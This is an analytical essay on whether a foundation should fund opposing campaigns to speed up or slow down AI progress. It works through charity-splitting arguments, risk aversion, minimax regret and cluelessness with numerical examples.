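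Landsburg's example is a donor who gives $100 to CARE, an aid organisation, and plans to give $100 to the American Cancer Society the next day. By choosing CARE first, the donor has judged that it can do more good with $100. That gift does not noticeably reduce world hunger, so CARE should still look like the better choice a day later. This holds even if the donor is unsure which charity is better, because the first $100 went to the best guess and nothing has happened since to change it. Few people would switch charities on hearing that a stranger had just given CARE $100, so Landsburg argues that the donor's own $100 is no reason to switch either. He suspects that people who split their gifts anyway want the satisfaction of having supported several causes.

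The mathematics is short, and *The one charity theorem* gives an informal proof. Let *u* be the total good done when *n* charities receive *x*₁, …, *xₙ* from the donor. If the amounts are small and *u* changes smoothly, then

*u*(*x*₁, …, *xₙ*) ≈ *u*(0) + *s*₁*x*₁ + … + *sₙxₙ*,

where *sᵢ* is the good that one more dollar does at charity *i*. With a fixed budget, this sum is largest when every dollar goes to the charity with the largest *s*. Uncertainty about the values of *s* makes no difference to the argument, because the donor can use the best estimate of each.

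An ordinary donor who ignores this advice loses very little. If $100 does 10 units of good at CARE and 9 at the cancer charity, splitting $200 evenly does 19 units instead of 20. Splitting money between two opposing campaigns is much worse, because one has a positive *s* and the other an equally large negative one. At *p* = 0.6 the values are +0.2 and −0.2 per $1 million, so an even split gains nothing.

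The journalist Felix Salmon, in *On giving to charity*, objects that people do not have a fixed giving budget. He imagines someone who has given $1,000 to cancer research when an earthquake strikes Honduras. The donor would probably find another $500 for the victims, and it would be perverse to refuse because the year's budget was used up. He adds that most people find it easier to give $50 to each of three charities than $150 to one. This is a good defence of a second gift that does some good, since it may replace a restaurant meal rather than a donation to a better charity. But it does not justify funding direct opposites, because a second gift that undoes the first does harm even if the donor would otherwise have spent the money on themselves.

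### Large funders and diminishing returns

Landsburg's argument applies less clearly to a foundation with $10 million. Econlib (2008) explains that only an extremely wealthy and extremely generous donor could turn the most important cause into the second most important. Kuhn, in *How many causes should you give to?*, similarly assumes that most individual charities are large enough to use a donor's ten-thousandth dollar about as well as the first. *Dialogue on Donation Splitting* concludes that someone giving less than $100,000 a year would "probably not" use up the best charity's best opportunities, though this could happen if its most useful programme needed only another $50,000.

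A foundation could easily give an AI policy group enough to reach diminishing returns. If a campaign group normally spends $3 million a year, a $10 million grant would more than quadruple its budget, and the last few million would probably achieve less than the first. Diminishing returns are the usual reason for a large funder to diversify. Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, concludes that the most persuasive reasons for splitting apply to large grant-making institutions, not to typical individual donors. Dickens (2016), in *How should a large donor prioritize cause areas?*, thinks even a large foundation should concentrate on a few causes, because returns to a whole cause seldom fall that quickly. Both could be right about AI, since a single campaign group might run out of good uses for money long before the field of AI safety does.

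Whatever the answer for charities in general, diminishing returns do not justify paying for direct opposites. Let *f*(*a*) be how far A moves the pace with *a* million dollars, and *g*(*b*) how far B moves it back with *b* million. Before counting other uses of the money, the expected value is

(2*p* − 1)(*f*(*a*) − *g*(*b*)).

Both functions may flatten out as the grants grow, but *g* still rises with every dollar B can use. If *p* is above one half, each of those dollars reduces the total. The foundation should fund A until the next $1 million would do more good elsewhere, then spend the rest there.

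For example, suppose the first $5 million for either campaign moves the pace by one unit per $1 million, and later money by only 0.3 units per $1 million. At *p* = 0.6, the first $5 million on A is worth 1 unit. The trustees have four options for the remaining $5 million:

- more for A, bringing the total to 1.3 units;
- the fellowships, bringing it to 1.5;
- leaving it in the bank, with the total still at 1;
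- B, bringing it to zero.

The trustees are right that A has little use for more money, but the rest would be best spent on the fellowships, and even leaving it in the bank is better than giving it to B. If anything, diminishing returns make B a worse choice, because the first dollars B receives would be its most effective and would undo more than the last dollars given to A achieved.

A very large funder might worry about changing the pace of AI too much. Suppose superintelligence is due 30 days too early, and $1 million moves the date by one day in either direction. A foundation with $50 million should spend $30 million on slowing AI down and stop. If it spent $40 million on slowing AI down and $10 million on speeding it up, it would reach the same date but spend an extra $20 million. Paying to speed AI up would make sense only if the foundation had already slowed it down too much and had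 no cheaper way to correct the mistake.

Another argument for diversifying is that it discourages charities from misleading donors. A charity that can win $10,000 by spending $5,000 on making itself look like the best comes out ahead, but it would lose money if no charity could receive more than $2,500. But the cap also reduces the reward for doing better work. A foundation that distrusts a campaign's claims can hold back part of the grant until it has checked them, which is cheaper than paying the campaign's opponents.

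### Where the netting argument can fail

The netting argument rests on five assumptions, each of which can fail. The first is that the two campaigns have equal and opposite effects. If one is stronger, they don't fully cancel, but that alone doesn't justify paying for both. If B moves the pace only half as far per dollar as A, an even split leaves 2.5 units of extra speed, which the foundation could have achieved by giving $2.5 million to A alone. Paying for both is justified only if it produces a further benefit, such as better-informed legislators, that neither campaign could produce by itself.

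The argument also assumes that the trustees know *p*. It still works if they are unsure of *p* but can say how likely each value is, because the formula is linear in *p* and they can use the average. For example, trustees who think *p* is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.8 can use 0.6. But some trustees may think that *p* lies somewhere between 0.4 and 0.8 and have no justified way to weigh the possibilities. They then have no average to use, so they cannot use the formula to decide which campaign to prefer.

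The example also assumes that the trustees decide only once. If they can watch both campaigns for a year and then drop one, the first grants may give them useful information. The essayist Brian Tomasik recommends trying many charity start-ups to learn which work best, because donors are bad at predicting the winners. But his advice depends on getting good feedback. A year of lobbying may show which campaign is better run, but it probably won't show whether faster AI is good for the world.

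Another donor can also cancel out a grant. If the trustees give $10 million to A and a rival foundation responds with $10 million for B, the pace does not change, even though neither foundation split its money. However, *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, an essay about the large grantmaker Coefficient Giving, argues that people are more likely to hedge well if they think independently in different organisations than if they all work in one office. That is a reason to want several funders who follow their own judgement, but not a reason for any one of them to pay for both campaigns.

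The last assumption is that money does the same amount of good in every possible world. A foundation may expect its grants for safety research to matter most if AI advances quickly. It could then reasonably fund a campaign to slow AI down while also buying shares that would rise if AI advanced quickly, such as a chip maker's. The shares would give it more money to spend if the campaign failed. A grant to the opposing campaign to speed AI up would not, because campaigners don't repay their donors when they win.

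## Do risk aversion, regret or a wish not to do harm justify backing both sides?

The netting argument compares average outcomes, but the trustees may care about other things too. One may dislike taking risks with the future, another may dread having paid for a disaster, and a third may not want to learn in ten years that the foundation picked the wrong side. Each has a reason to prefer an even split to spending the whole $10 million on one campaign. But the foundation could also fund neither campaign, so the split is justified only if it is better than that option as well.

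### Risk aversion about how the world goes

A person who is risk-averse about something prefers a sure amount of it to a gamble with the same average. Suppose the trustees feel this way about how well the world goes, and think speed is equally likely to help or harm. Spending $10 million on speed would then do either 10 units of good or 10 units of harm, a gamble they would dislike. If the two campaigns cancel exactly, an even split removes the risk. Funding neither also removes it, and leaves the $10 million for the security fellowships, which would do 1 unit of good.

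The split is less safe if the campaigns succeed or fail independently. Each $5 million again has a one-in-two chance of causing a ten-day shift, and each day is worth one unit. The standard deviation of the result (a common measure of spread) is then about 12 units if the trustees fund two separate efforts for speed, about 7 if they fund one on each side, and zero if they fund neither.

Risk aversion about the world can still be a reason to fund one side. Suppose advanced AI is equally likely to prove dangerous or safe, and the world will be worth 25 units if it is dangerous and 100 if it is safe. A campaign to slow AI does 10 units of good in the dangerous case and 10 units of harm in the safe one, which changes these values to 35 and 90. The average stays at 62.5, but the worse case improves. An even split between the two sides leaves the values at 25 and 100, so trustees who care most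 about the dangerous case should prefer funding only the campaign to slow AI.

Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) reach a similar conclusion about an election in *On the desire to make a difference*. Their donor, Catalina, can improve the country after the election in proportion to how well she knows the winning party, and nobody can say how likely either party is to win. If she befriends both, she can do the same amount of good whoever wins. But if she cares about how the country fares rather than about her own contribution, she should tend to befriend only the party whose victory would be worse for the country.

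### When the first bet is irreversible

A counter-bet can hedge a risk that the foundation already carries and cannot drop. Bhattacharjya and Shachter (2012), in *Three new sensitivity analysis methods for influence diagrams*, give the example of a coin toss that pays $50 on heads and costs $50 on tails. A risk-averse person would pay to avoid either this deal or its reverse if offered alone. But if they were stuck with the first deal, they should be willing to pay for the second, because the two together always come to zero.

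They use a measure called the value of perfect hedging, which Thomas Seyller introduced in 2008. It is the most a person should pay for the best possible side deal whose payoff depends only on one uncertain quantity, such as the coin, and averages zero. A certain equivalent is the sure amount that a person finds exactly as good as a gamble. For someone whose risk aversion is the same at every level of wealth,

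value of perfect hedging = certain equivalent with the hedge − certain equivalent without it.

Hedging a quantity has no value for people who care only about their average result, or for people whose results don't depend on that quantity. Unlike information, a hedge can be valuable even if it doesn't change any of a person's other decisions.

Suppose the foundation gave $10 million to the campaign for speed last year and cannot get it back. The grant will do 10 units of good or 10 of harm, with equal chances. Suppose also that the trustees value a result of *x* units at −*e*^(−0.1*x*), a standard formula for constant risk aversion. The certain equivalent of the old grant is then

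−10 ln(½*e*⁻¹ + ½*e*) ≈ −4.3 units.

Giving a second $10 million to the campaign for slowing would remove this risk, but the fellowships would do 1 unit less good, so the trustees would gain about 3.3 units by their own standard. They should stop slightly short of a full hedge, because the last $1 million would remove a risk that they value at only 0.05 units, while the fellowships would do 0.1 units of good with the same money. If *p*, the chance that speed helps, were 0.6, the hedge would also cancel 2 units of expected good from the old grant, and the gain would fall to about 1.7 units.

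None of this supports planning from the start to fund both campaigns, because at that point there is no risk to remove. If the contract allows the funder to cancel any unpaid part of last year's grant, doing so is also cheaper than paying for an opposing campaign.

A hedge also works better when it depends on the same thing as the original risk. Bhattacharjya and Shachter consider an oil-field owner whose uncertain profits are worth as much to her as a guaranteed $38.99 million. A perfect hedge on the amount of oil in the field is worth $7.68 million to her, and one on the oil price is worth $3.26 million. A hedge on the gold price is worth only $1.61 million, because the gold price doesn't affect her profits and only tends to move with the oil price. A campaign to slow AI is similarly an imperfect hedge, because it may fail in the year that the campaign to speed it up succeeds.

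A hedge also makes less sense when the effect is small. Someone who is risk-averse about the whole world has little reason to insure against a ten-day shift in AI progress, just as someone with $1 million has little reason to insure against losing $5. The risk-averse person would want about the same amount of slowing whether or not the foundation had made last year's grant, and would be as ready to offset a stranger's grant as the foundation's own. The case for a hedge is stronger if the foundation helped launch an AI company that now supports itself on its own revenue and strongly affects the pace of the whole field. Withdrawing support would no longer stop the company, so funding work against it may be the only way left to reduce the risk.

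### Aversion to having done harm oneself

A trustee may worry less about how the world goes than about whether the foundation made it worse. Greaves and colleagues call this attitude difference-making risk aversion, which is risk aversion about the difference one makes oneself, compared with doing nothing. In their example, Mustafa can give $1,000 to a charity that distributes bed nets or one that treats parasitic worms, or split it between them. He thinks each charity has a 50 percent chance of doing no net good in the long run. Splitting the money may reduce the chance that his donation achieves nothing to 25 percent.

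Splitting helps Mustafa because the worst he expects from either charity is that it does nothing. When two campaigns are direct opposites and both have an effect, a split guarantees that one grant does good and the other does harm. The blog post *Diversify Your Moral Risk Portfolio* defends splitting as a way to make sure of doing some good. If a donor gives to three speculative causes, each with a 30 percent chance of being worthwhile, the chance that at least one is worthwhile is about two-thirds. A commenter replies that most people in effective altruism want to do more good than harm overall, and would not want to do some good along with a lot of harm. Trustees who want to be sure they do no harm should fund neither campaign, since even a split can do harm if only one side succeeds.

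Some writers also question the attitude itself. Snowden (2015), in *Does risk aversion give an agent with purely altruistic preferences a good reason...*, argues that risk aversion is unjustified when a person's preferences are altruistic, so someone making a single gift should choose one charity. His later chapter on giving to several charities distinguishes choices that affect oneself from choices that affect others. People who buy insurance pay to reduce their own risk, but when a foundation bets on the pace of AI, other people bear nearly all of the risk. Snowden concludes that someone choosing for others should maximise their expected welfare. *Better difference-making views*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the attitude partly egoistic and "not very impartial". The people harmed by faster AI are no worse off if the trustees paid for it than if somebody else did.

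Greaves and colleagues support this charge with a case in which the attitude leads a donor to choose a worse prospect for the world. A fair coin decides how good the world will be:

| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Option 1 | 20 | 10 |
| Option 2 | 10 | 20 + *x* |

Option 1 gives the world an even chance of 10 or 20. Option 2 gives it an even chance of 10 or slightly more than 20, so anyone who cares only about the world should choose option 2 whenever *x* is above zero. But compared with doing nothing, option 1 makes a difference of 10 either way, while option 2 makes a difference of 0 on heads and 20 + *x* on tails. A donor who is averse to risk in that difference will choose option 1 if *x* is small enough. If the donor values each difference at its square root, option 1 wins for any *x* below 20. (The paper mentions only values below 2.5.)

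The attitude can also make several donors do worse together. In the philosophers' other main example, Rio and Renzo each choose between a safe project and a risky one. The safe project saves two lives but does a small harm. The risky one saves either four lives or none, and if both men choose it, one is certain to save four and the other none. If the harm is small enough, each man chooses the safe project to avoid the risk of saving no one himself. Together they save four lives and do the small harm twice, when the two risky projects would certainly have saved four lives without any harm. They could avoid this by caring only about the difference they make as a pair. Greaves and colleagues reply that nothing seems to justify stopping at two people, and that once the group includes everyone, the attitude is close to ordinary concern for the world.

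A trustee who took the attitude seriously might never fund anything. *Better difference-making views* describes an action that is exactly as likely to set off a tornado, through a long chain of accidents, as doing nothing is. If acting and doing nothing would set off tornadoes in different circumstances, the action counts as risky, because in some cases the donor will have caused a tornado that inaction would have avoided. Almost any grant has such remote effects, including one for the fellowships. Which act counts as risky also depends on what counts as doing nothing. If the foundation already pays both campaigns by standing order and treats continuing to pay as doing nothing, then stopping either payment becomes the risky act.

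It is also hard to say what counts as making a difference when the harm is a catastrophe. Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization* asks whether work on existential risk makes a difference only if it averts a catastrophe that would otherwise have occurred, or whether lowering the probability is enough. The same question applies to harm. If the foundation does harm only when its grant causes a catastrophe that would not otherwise have occurred, a shift of ten days will almost certainly do none. But if raising the probability is enough, the foundation does harm whenever it backs the wrong side, even if no catastrophe occurs.

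Many donors still split their gifts, some of them to reduce risk. In an experiment by the economist Clair Null, 200 donors divided a gift between a charity they already supported and several development charities. Most gave to more than one development charity, even when the charities' matching rates differed. By splitting, they gave up matching money worth 25 percent of their gifts. About two-thirds of those who split did so for the satisfaction of giving to several charities, and the rest because they were risk-averse about how much good their gifts would do.

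One defence of these donors is that people who feel they are wasting their money may stop giving. In Snowden's simple model of giving over time, some caution now can be part of a reasonable plan to stay motivated. *Diversify Your Moral Risk Portfolio* says that its author, if he had to choose a single charity, would talk himself into the one he felt best about and probably do less good. A foundation might face the same problem if its board would close the whole AI programme after one embarrassing failure. That is a fair reason to choose safer grants, but the fellowships would be safer than two rival campaigns, and having to explain why it funded both campaigns might also embarrass the board.

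A better defence starts from the common belief that doing harm is worse than failing to help. A trustee may think the foundation has no right to gamble with other people's lives, even at favourable odds. Greaves and colleagues leave room for this view, since they do not assume that only consequences matter and conclude only that the attitude is not an expression of pure benevolence. But a duty not to impose risks on strangers counts against both the campaign for speed and the campaign for slowing, so it too favours funding neither.

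The duty not to do harm might support a counter-grant if the foundation had already done damage. People generally think that someone who causes harm should help repair it, and that a bystander owes less. This would explain why trustees might offset their own past grant but ignore a stranger's, which risk aversion about how the world turns out cannot explain. But the trustees do not know whether their old grant helped or harmed. If speed turns out to help, they have nothing to repair, and the counter-grant will itself do harm.

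### Minimax regret

*Better difference-making views* suggests several ways to improve difference-making risk aversion. One is to compare each option with the best one available instead of with doing nothing. Minimax regret is a well-known rule that does this. An option's regret is how far its result falls short of the best result the person could have had, once the facts are known, and the rule is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. It needs no probabilities, which appeals to trustees who have no idea what number to use for *p*.

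The economist Charles Manski has used the rule to argue for diversification in public policy. In his standard case, a planner must give every patient one of two treatments without knowing which is better. Let *G* be the most that the new treatment could gain over the old one, per patient, and let *L* be the most that it could lose. If a share *x* of the patients get the new treatment, the planner's regret could be as high as (1 − *x*)*G* if the new treatment is better, and as high as *xL* if the old one is. The larger of these is smallest when they are equal, which happens at

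*x* = *G* / (*G* + *L*).

If either treatment could be better, this share is more than zero and less than one, so the planner should use both. For example, suppose the new treatment could save anywhere from 10 fewer to 30 more patients in every 100 than the old one. The planner should give it to 75 percent of patients. The worst regret is then 7.5 deaths per 100 patients, compared with 10 if everyone gets the new treatment and 30 if everyone gets the old one.

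Unlike Manski's planner, who has to treat everybody, the trustees can choose not to fund a campaign. The table applies minimax regret to their $10 million. It keeps the same numbers as before and subtracts the fellowships' 1 unit of good from any choice that uses up the money.

| Choice | Result if speed helps | Result if speed harms | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on speed | 9 | −11 | 20 |
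| All on slowing | −11 | 9 | 20 |
| Even split | −1 | −1 | 10 |
| Neither campaign | 0 | 0 | 9 |

Without the last row, the even split would be the best choice, as Manski's formula predicts. Funding neither campaign is better by 1 unit, which is the cost of the money. The gap equals that cost whatever the stakes. If the right campaign does *v* units of good, the wrong one does *v* units of harm and the money costs *c*, then the worst regret is *v* for the even split and *v* − *c* for funding neither. Smaller grants and uneven splits do no better than funding neither in this symmetrical case. The trustees would have reason to split the $10 million only if they had to spend it all on campaigns about the pace of AI, for instance under the terms of a bequest.

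When the stakes are lopsided, minimax regret does favour giving some money to a campaign, but only to one. Suppose that $10 million on speed does 10 units of good if speed helps and 40 units of harm if it harms, and that the campaign for slowing has the opposite effects. If the trustees had to spend everything on the two campaigns, they would minimise their worst regret, at 16 units, by giving $8 million to slowing and $2 million to speed. But giving $6 million to slowing alone has the same effect on the pace, and the $4 million left for the fellowships reduces the worst regret to 15.6.

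A trustee who wants to limit regret does have a good reason to fund both sides when the bets are on different states of the world, as in the following example. Suppose $10 million spent on either alignment research or preparations for a long halt does 10 units of good in the state it is meant for and none in the other. The money again costs 1 unit. Funding one of the two has a worst regret of 10, and funding neither has a worst regret of 9. An even split does 5 units of good in either state, so its worst regret is 5.

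Trustees who have a view about *p* can do much less good by following the rule. Even if they were 90 percent sure that speed helps, they would fund neither campaign under minimax regret, although the campaign for speed would do 7 more units of good on average than the fellowships.

An option that nobody would choose can also change the answer. Suppose the trustees are deciding only between funding the campaign for slowing and funding neither campaign. The worst regret is 11 from funding slowing and 9 from funding neither, so they fund neither. Somebody then proposes a reckless campaign that would do 30 units of good if speed harms and 100 units of harm if speed helps. Its worst regret is 100, so they reject it. But the good it might have done raises the worst regret to 30 from funding neither and only 21 from funding the ordinary campaign for slowing, so they should now fund that campaign.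 *Better difference-making views* accepts that its own proposals have the same defect, but considers it tolerable if there is a good enough reason for it. A trustee who wanted the foundation to back slowing could exploit the defect by adding a bad enough proposal to the agenda.

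## What changes if no probability can be put on the sign?

The trustees can use the netting argument while unsure of *p*, the chance that faster AI helps, as long as they have an average value for it. But after months of reading they may see strong reasons on both sides and feel that any number would be made up. Philosophers call this cluelessness, and some think it affects almost every attempt to improve the long-run future.

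### Simple and complex cluelessness

Mogensen, in *Maximal cluelessness* (2019), retells a story about Johann Kühberger, who as a boy saved another boy, supposedly Adolf Hitler, from drowning in the Danube. Any rescue might turn out that badly, but it might also save a child who grows up to prevent a war, and the rescuer has no more reason to expect one than the other. Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), calls this simple cluelessness. The unknown effects of acting mirror those of standing by, so the rescuer can treat them as cancelling and think only about the drowning child.

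In complex cluelessness, a person has weighty reasons to expect both good and bad effects, but no justified way to compare them. Greaves's example is bed nets against malaria. Saving children may increase the population, or parents who expect their children to survive may have fewer of them. Studies disagree on whether the fall in births offsets the lives saved fully or only partly. It is also unclear whether a larger population would be good, since more people put more strain on nature but also invent more. Even a tiny effect on the risk of human extinction could matter more than all the lives saved directly.

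Mogensen concludes that someone who wants only to do the most good need not prefer a charity that saves a child's life for about $4,500 to Make-A-Wish, which spends about $7,500 to grant one sick child's wish. He is inclined to believe the usual view that the life-saving charity is better, but he cannot find a theory of rational choice that supports it and also takes the uncertainty seriously.

The trustees' cluelessness about the pace of AI is complex too. They have specific reasons to think a slowdown would help and specific reasons to think it would do harm, so they can't assume that the effects cancel out.

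### Why "no idea" is not fifty-fifty

Many philosophers represent this state of mind with a credal set, which contains every probability a person regards as reasonable. Suppose the trustees accept any value of *p* from 0.3 to 0.7. They do not regard these values as equally likely, which would give an average of 0.5. *A note against the maximality rule* (JohannWolfgang, 2026) gives a similar example, a range of 0.45 to 0.65 for the chance that an AI pause lowers existential risk.

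A puzzle by Daniel Ellsberg, which Mogensen uses, shows that people treat unknown chances differently from known ones. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single estimate of the urn's contents fits both choices, because the first implies fewer than 30 black balls and the second implies more than 30.

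An unknown chance doesn't always call for a credal set, however. Mogensen borrows another case from the philosopher James Joyce, in which someone draws a coin at random from an urn of biased coins. For every coin that favours one side, the urn holds another that favours the opposite side equally, so the probability that the drawn coin lands on a given side is exactly one half, even though it could have any bias. The trustees would be in the same position if every argument for speed were matched by an equally strong argument against it, but they have no reason to think that is the case.

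As before, suppose $1 million moves the pace by one unit, worth one unit of good or harm. Another donor offers to add 0.1 units of good if the trustees give all $10 million to the campaign for speed (A) instead of the campaign for slowing (B). If *p* is exactly 0.5, the campaigns are tied without the bonus, so the bonus makes A better. If *p* could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7, B may still be better by as much as 7.9 units, so the bonus doesn't decide between them. Philosophers call this insensitivity to mild sweetening. Only a bonus of more than 8 units would make A better across the whole range, so learning that one campaign has a slightly better director would hardly help the trustees choose.

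### What the maximality rule permits

A person with a credal set needs a rule for making choices. Mogensen defends maximality, which rules out an option only if some other option has a higher expected value under every probability in the set. He claims only that nobody has found a clearly better rule, not that maximality is correct.

The table gives the expected value of several uses of the $10 million. The security fellowships again do 0.1 units of good per $1 million.

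| Use of the $10 million | *p* = 0.3 | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on A | −4 | 0 | 4 |
| All on B | 4 | 0 | −4 |
| $5 million on each | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $7 million on A, $3 million on B | −1.6 | 0 | 1.6 |
| $4 million on A, $6 million on fellowships | −1 | 0.6 | 2.2 |
| Fellowships | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the trustees had to spend everything on the two campaigns, maximality would permit A, B and any split between them, since none of these is better than another in every column. But that gives them no reason to choose a split over backing A alone or tossing a coin, which are just as permissible.

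Once the fellowships are available, maximality rules out the even split, because the fellowships do 1 unit more good whatever *p* is. It also rules out the 7–3 split, because giving $4 million to A has the same effect on the pace and leaves $6 million for the fellowships, which adds 0.6 units in every column. It rules out any other mix of exact opposites too, because the trustees can always take equal amounts from both campaigns and spend the money on something useful. The netting argument therefore doesn't need a value for *p*. A small bonus is enough to decide between two options that are equal under every probability, such as an even split and doing nothing, though it cannot decide between A and B.

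A more cautious rule, Γ-maxmin, is to choose the option whose lowest expected value is highest. That value is −4 for either campaign alone, 0 for the even split and 1 for the fellowships, so the fellowships rank first, then the split, then a single campaign. Mogensen thinks people can rationally be that pessimistic but don't have to be.

The philosopher Adam Elga objects to credal sets using a pair of opposing bets. A person is offered two bets, one right after the other. The first pays $15 if a certain claim is false and costs $10 if it is true. The second pays $15 if the claim is true and costs $10 if it is false. If the claim's probability could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, the expected value of each bet is between −$2.50 and $7.50. Maximality therefore permits the person to refuse both, even though accepting both would bring in $5 for certain. Mogensen notes that defenders of maximality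 can call refusing both bets irrational only if they deny that a series of choices is rational whenever each choice in it is.

The trustees could make the opposite mistake by judging each grant separately. Maximality permits them to give $5 million to A in January and then, because that money is already spent, $5 million to B in June. Together the two grants would do less good than the fellowships, whatever the value of *p*. A foundation that follows maximality should therefore apply it to the whole year's grants before making any of them.

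### The argument from unawareness

The researcher Anthony DiGiovanni thinks the problem is much more general. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, summarises his argument in three premises:

1. To prefer one action to another on impartial grounds, a person needs some reason to expect that an idealised version of themselves, able to add up all the consequences, would give it the higher expected value. A rule of thumb in its favour isn't enough.
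2. If a person's understanding of the consequences is vague enough, they have no reason to expect this of either action, or to expect the two to come out equal. They should not settle on a precise number, and should not force themselves to make a best guess either.
3. Everyone's understanding of the total consequences of any two actions is in fact that vague.

It follows that nobody has impartial grounds for preferring any action to any other. DiGiovanni doesn't conclude that nothing matters, since people can still act out of honesty or compassion.

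The third premise is about unawareness. People can describe most futures only in broad terms, such as "misaligned AI takes over", which cover worlds of very different value, and there are other futures that nobody has thought of. DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, applies this to work on AI control, which aims to stop AI systems from doing damage even if they have goals of their own. He supposes that such work could lower the chance of a permanent AI takeover by up to 2 percentage points or raise it by up to 1. It might raise the chance, for example, by making companies complacent or speeding up their research. With similar ranges for other futures, the work does good under some estimates and harm under others. DiGiovanni says that he made the numbers up, and that this is the point, because nobody has grounds for narrower ranges.

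He distinguishes two ways an intervention can go wrong. Its intended outcome may not be good, or it may fail to achieve that outcome without doing more harm elsewhere. The trustees face both problems, since they would need to know that a slower pace is better and that a campaign for slowing would achieve it without, say, provoking a backlash.

DiGiovanni argues that we can't assume unknown considerations for and against an action cancel on average, because not knowing which way they point is different from knowing that they are equally likely to point either way. Suppose people who campaign for the welfare of AI systems discover that public sympathy for AI could make an AI takeover easier. This should probably change what they expect of the considerations they have not yet found, but nobody can say by how much. Even if the unknown considerations had seemed balanced before, there is no reason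 to think they still are.

A commenter, Robi Rahman, objected that this is good news, because if a discovery shows which way earlier estimates were biased, people should correct them and act on the result. DiGiovanni replied that the evidence suggests corrections in several directions, and that an ambiguous update is "fundamentally different from 'no update'". His reply works only if the evidence is that mixed. If most discoveries about a type of grant had pointed the same way, a funder could reasonably lean that way too.

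### What the critics say

EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026) collected responses to the argument in August, and Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, report that its essay competition received 76 entries. The judges were Mogensen, DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton, a researcher whose ideas DiGiovanni draws on. They awarded several prizes but not the largest, worth up to $50,000, because no essay had significantly changed their minds. All three had already worked on the case for cluelessness, so their decision is weak evidence of how strong the essays were.

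Some critics point out that people have to choose something. DiGiovanni accepts this, but says that having to choose between A and B doesn't create an impartial reason to choose A. He seems right, and his reply also applies to the even split, since having to do something with their money doesn't give trustees an impartial reason to split it.

Other critics argue that because people predict geopolitical events better than chance, their guesses about which actions do more good may be better than chance too. DiGiovanni replies that such forecasts are weak evidence about the very long run, where different forces may be at work and nobody can check the results. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objects that people are also unaware of a great deal when they make ordinary decisions, yet are not clueless about those. DiGiovanni answers that people are clueless when a comparison depends on arbitrary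 choices about how to fill in the details. His argument therefore depends mostly on the third premise, and he admits that disagreements about it depend partly on intuitions that are hard to explain.

Buhler (2026), in *The Train to Arbitraryland*, proposes a way to test that premise. He starts with an easy case, a button that is certain to cause a catastrophe, and adds realistic complications one at a time to see where a justified preference becomes arbitrary. Nobody has shown that the preference always becomes arbitrary before the case becomes realistic. West (2026), in *Unawareness as a computational constraint*, thinks people often have the relevant facts and lack only the time to combine them. If that is true of the pace debate, more analysis might narrow the trustees' range for *p*.

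Another objection is that people with incomparable options can lose out through a series of permitted swaps. Trustees who plan to fund A with the other donor's bonus may switch to B, since neither is better, and later switch to A without the bonus, losing 0.1 units for nothing. DiGiovanni replies that the objection assumes people should ignore their earlier choices when making later ones, which he finds less plausible than his first premise. The trustees can avoid the loss by remembering what they turned down.

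Magnus Vinding, who shared second prize, objects that a single probability can make too much difference under maximality. If the trustees' range for *p* were 0.56 to 0.7, A would be better than the fellowships at every value in the range. Adding 0.54 would make the two incomparable. He suggests measuring how strongly the evidence favours an option. One of his formulas takes the range of expected values for each of two options and divides the difference between the midpoints by the sum of the half-widths. With *p* between 0.4 and 0.7, A is worth between −2 and 4 and B between −4 and 2, so A's score against B is 2/6, or about 0.33. Clifton doubts that anyone knows the limits of their credal set well enough to use such a formula, and moving one end of the trustees' range slightly would change the score.

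In *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions*, Thornley (2026) accepts credal sets but argues that they still rule out many actions. Suppose one option does 40 units of good for certain, a second does 100 if speed helps and none if it harms, and a third does the reverse. If the probability *p* that speed helps can be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, each bet has an expected value between 30 and 70, so neither is better than the safe option at every value of *p*. But tossing a fair coin to choose between the bets has an expected value of 50 whatever *p* is, so taking the safe option is a mistake.

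Thornley recommends choosing an option that is better than all the others under at least one probability in the set. The trustees could then choose A (best if *p* is above 0.55), B (best if *p* is below 0.45) or the fellowships (best in between), but never a split. Clifton calls this "a very thin form of support". Working for a relatively responsible AI company might be the best option under one probability but terrible under another, where leaving and campaigning for a pause would be better. Clifton would not let such weak support override other moral views. It is also hard to tell which options qualify. Thornley proposed a test that compares each option with close variants, such as giving a cent more or a cent less, but he accepted in the comments that it doesn't work for ruling options out.

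DiGiovanni concedes in *Should you go with your best guess?* that maximality permits a counterintuitively wide range of actions. He attributes this to the enormous ambition of impartial ethics rather than to maximality itself. A foundation with a narrower aim, such as protecting people now alive over the next 20 years, could therefore accept much of his argument and still have grounds for preferring some grants to others.

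### When the campaigns may not cancel

Cluelessness can also weaken the netting argument, because the trustees may not know how far the two campaigns cancel. Suppose $1 million still moves the pace up by one unit if it goes to A, but moves it down by *k* units if it goes to B. The expected value of the even split is then

5(2*p* − 1)(1 − *k*).

If *k* could be anything from 0 to 2, the split is worth between −2 and 2. The fellowships, worth 1, are no longer better in every case, so maximality permits the split. This result requires a lot of doubt about *k*. If the trustees could narrow *k* to between 0.6 and 1.4, the split would be worth at most 0.8 and the fellowships would always be better.

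Even when maximality permits the split, there is no reason to choose it, because at least one of A alone, B alone and the fellowships does more good than the split whatever the true values of *p* and *k*. Thornley's rule would still exclude the split, and Γ-maxmin would still rank the fellowships higher, because the split could now do 2 units of harm.

Not knowing how faster AI would change the world weakens the netting argument less than one might expect. If the two campaigns leave the pace of AI exactly as it was, they prevent every consequence a change of pace would have had, including those nobody has thought of, so the trustees don't need to identify the consequences to know they have prevented them.

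The campaigns' other effects may not cancel out. For instance, both might make AI a partisan issue or use up legislators' patience with the subject, and two campaigns could do more of this than one. If the trustees cannot tell whether such effects are good or bad overall, they cannot say on impartial grounds whether funding both is better or worse than funding neither, so they would still need a positive reason to spend the $10 million.

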